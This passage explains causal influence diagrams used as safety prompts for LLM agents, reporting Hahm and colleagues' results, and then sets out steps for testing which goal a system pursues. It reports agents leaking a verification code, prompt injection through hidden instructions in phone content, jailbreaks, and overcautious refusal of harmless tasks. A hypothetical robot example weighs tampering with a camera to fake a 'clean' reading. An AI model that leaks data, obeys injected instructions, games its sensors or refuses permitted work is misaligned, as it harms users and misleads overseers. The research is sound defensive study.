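Influence diagrams can also guide a language model without any claim about the model's goals. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models draw a diagram of each task before acting on it. The diagram again serves its original purpose of advising a decision-maker, but here the decision-maker also draws it.

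The model receives the user's instruction and a list of available actions. It builds the diagram by calling functions, based on the PyCID library, that add nodes and arrows. Another function checks for cycles and disconnected parts. The utility nodes include aims such as completing the task and harms such as violating privacy. The software then turns the diagram into text and puts it at the start of the prompt. Before each action, the model identifies which node matches the current stage and works out how to act safely and helpfully. After each action, it may revise the diagram to include new information. The model reads the diagram as a list of causes and effects and does not calculate an optimal policy from it.

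In one task, a user asks a phone assistant to share the latest text message, which contains a verification code. With an ordinary safety prompt, GPT-4o noted that it should not share sensitive information and then shared the message anyway. GPT-4o asked for the user's consent when it was given a diagram with a node for privacy violation.

Hahm and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on phone tasks (MobileSafetyBench), 4,050 cases of risky code (RedCode-Exec) and a set of openly harmful requests (AgentHarm). For GPT-4o the results were:

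| Measure | Safety prompt | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk phone tasks refused | about 26% | 80.0% |
| Risky code refused | 30.8% | 46.9% |
| Risky code that caused the intended harm | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Harmful requests refused | about 74% | 86.9% |
| Harmful requests refused despite a jailbreak prompt | 51.1% | 74.4% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in phone content resisted | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

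Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared partway through a task. For example, a user asks the assistant to follow a friend's suggestion, and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft. Without revisions, GPT-4o's refusal rate on high-risk phone tasks fell from 80.0% to 37.1%. The rate barely changed on risky code tasks, because the danger was already visible in the instructions.

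The method roughly tripled the price of each action. On risky code, using a smaller model to draw the diagrams halved the total price with about the same results. According to the paper's text, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet became up to 14% less helpful on low-risk phone tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading messages, although a figure caption describes GPT-4o's helpfulness as nearly unchanged. In AgentHarm, models with diagrams also refused more of the harmless tasks that resembled harmful ones, such as buying distilled water on the dark web.

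The diagram's reliability depends on the model that draws it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added false nodes because of malicious instructions they had read, and the method did little to protect them from such attacks. Hahm and colleagues compared their method with shorter safety prompts, not with an equally detailed list of risks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the graph. A node called "privacy" in a model's diagram also does not show that the model pursues privacy. An analyst would have to test that like any other candidate.

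### Stating the assumption and its evidence

An analyst can make the choice of utility node open to checking by recording it in these steps:

1. Say which system the decision node represents: a training process, a finished model, or a model together with its prompt and tools.
2. Define the utility node precisely enough that someone could measure it. Say whether it is a function in the system's code, a reward used in training, or a guess about what the system learned to pursue.
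3. Name at least one rival that predicts the same behaviour in every situation observed so far. For a system that answers questions, an obvious rival to correct answers is answers that the evaluator would approve.
4. Find a situation in which the candidates favour different actions. Make sure the system can learn what its actions now lead to, then record what it does.
5. Repeat the incentive analysis for every candidate that still fits. If they all give the same verdict, the analysis does not depend on the choice between them.
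6. List the conditions that the evidence covers, and those in which the system will work but nobody has tested it.

A record for the cleaning robot might read as follows:

The decision node represents the robot after training has ended. The utility node represents a clean floor after the robot acts, minus a penalty for the action. This is a guess about what the robot learned to pursue. The rival guess is that it learned to pursue a "clean" reading from the camera. With the camera out of reach, the robot cleaned in 200 of 200 trials, which fits both guesses. We then showed it that a covered camera always reads "clean" and put the camera within reach. It cleaned in 194 of 200 trials, which fits the first guess much better than the second. The robot has an instrumental control incentive on the camera's condition if it pursues readings, but not if it pursues clean floors. We have not tested the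 robot with other sensors or after further training.
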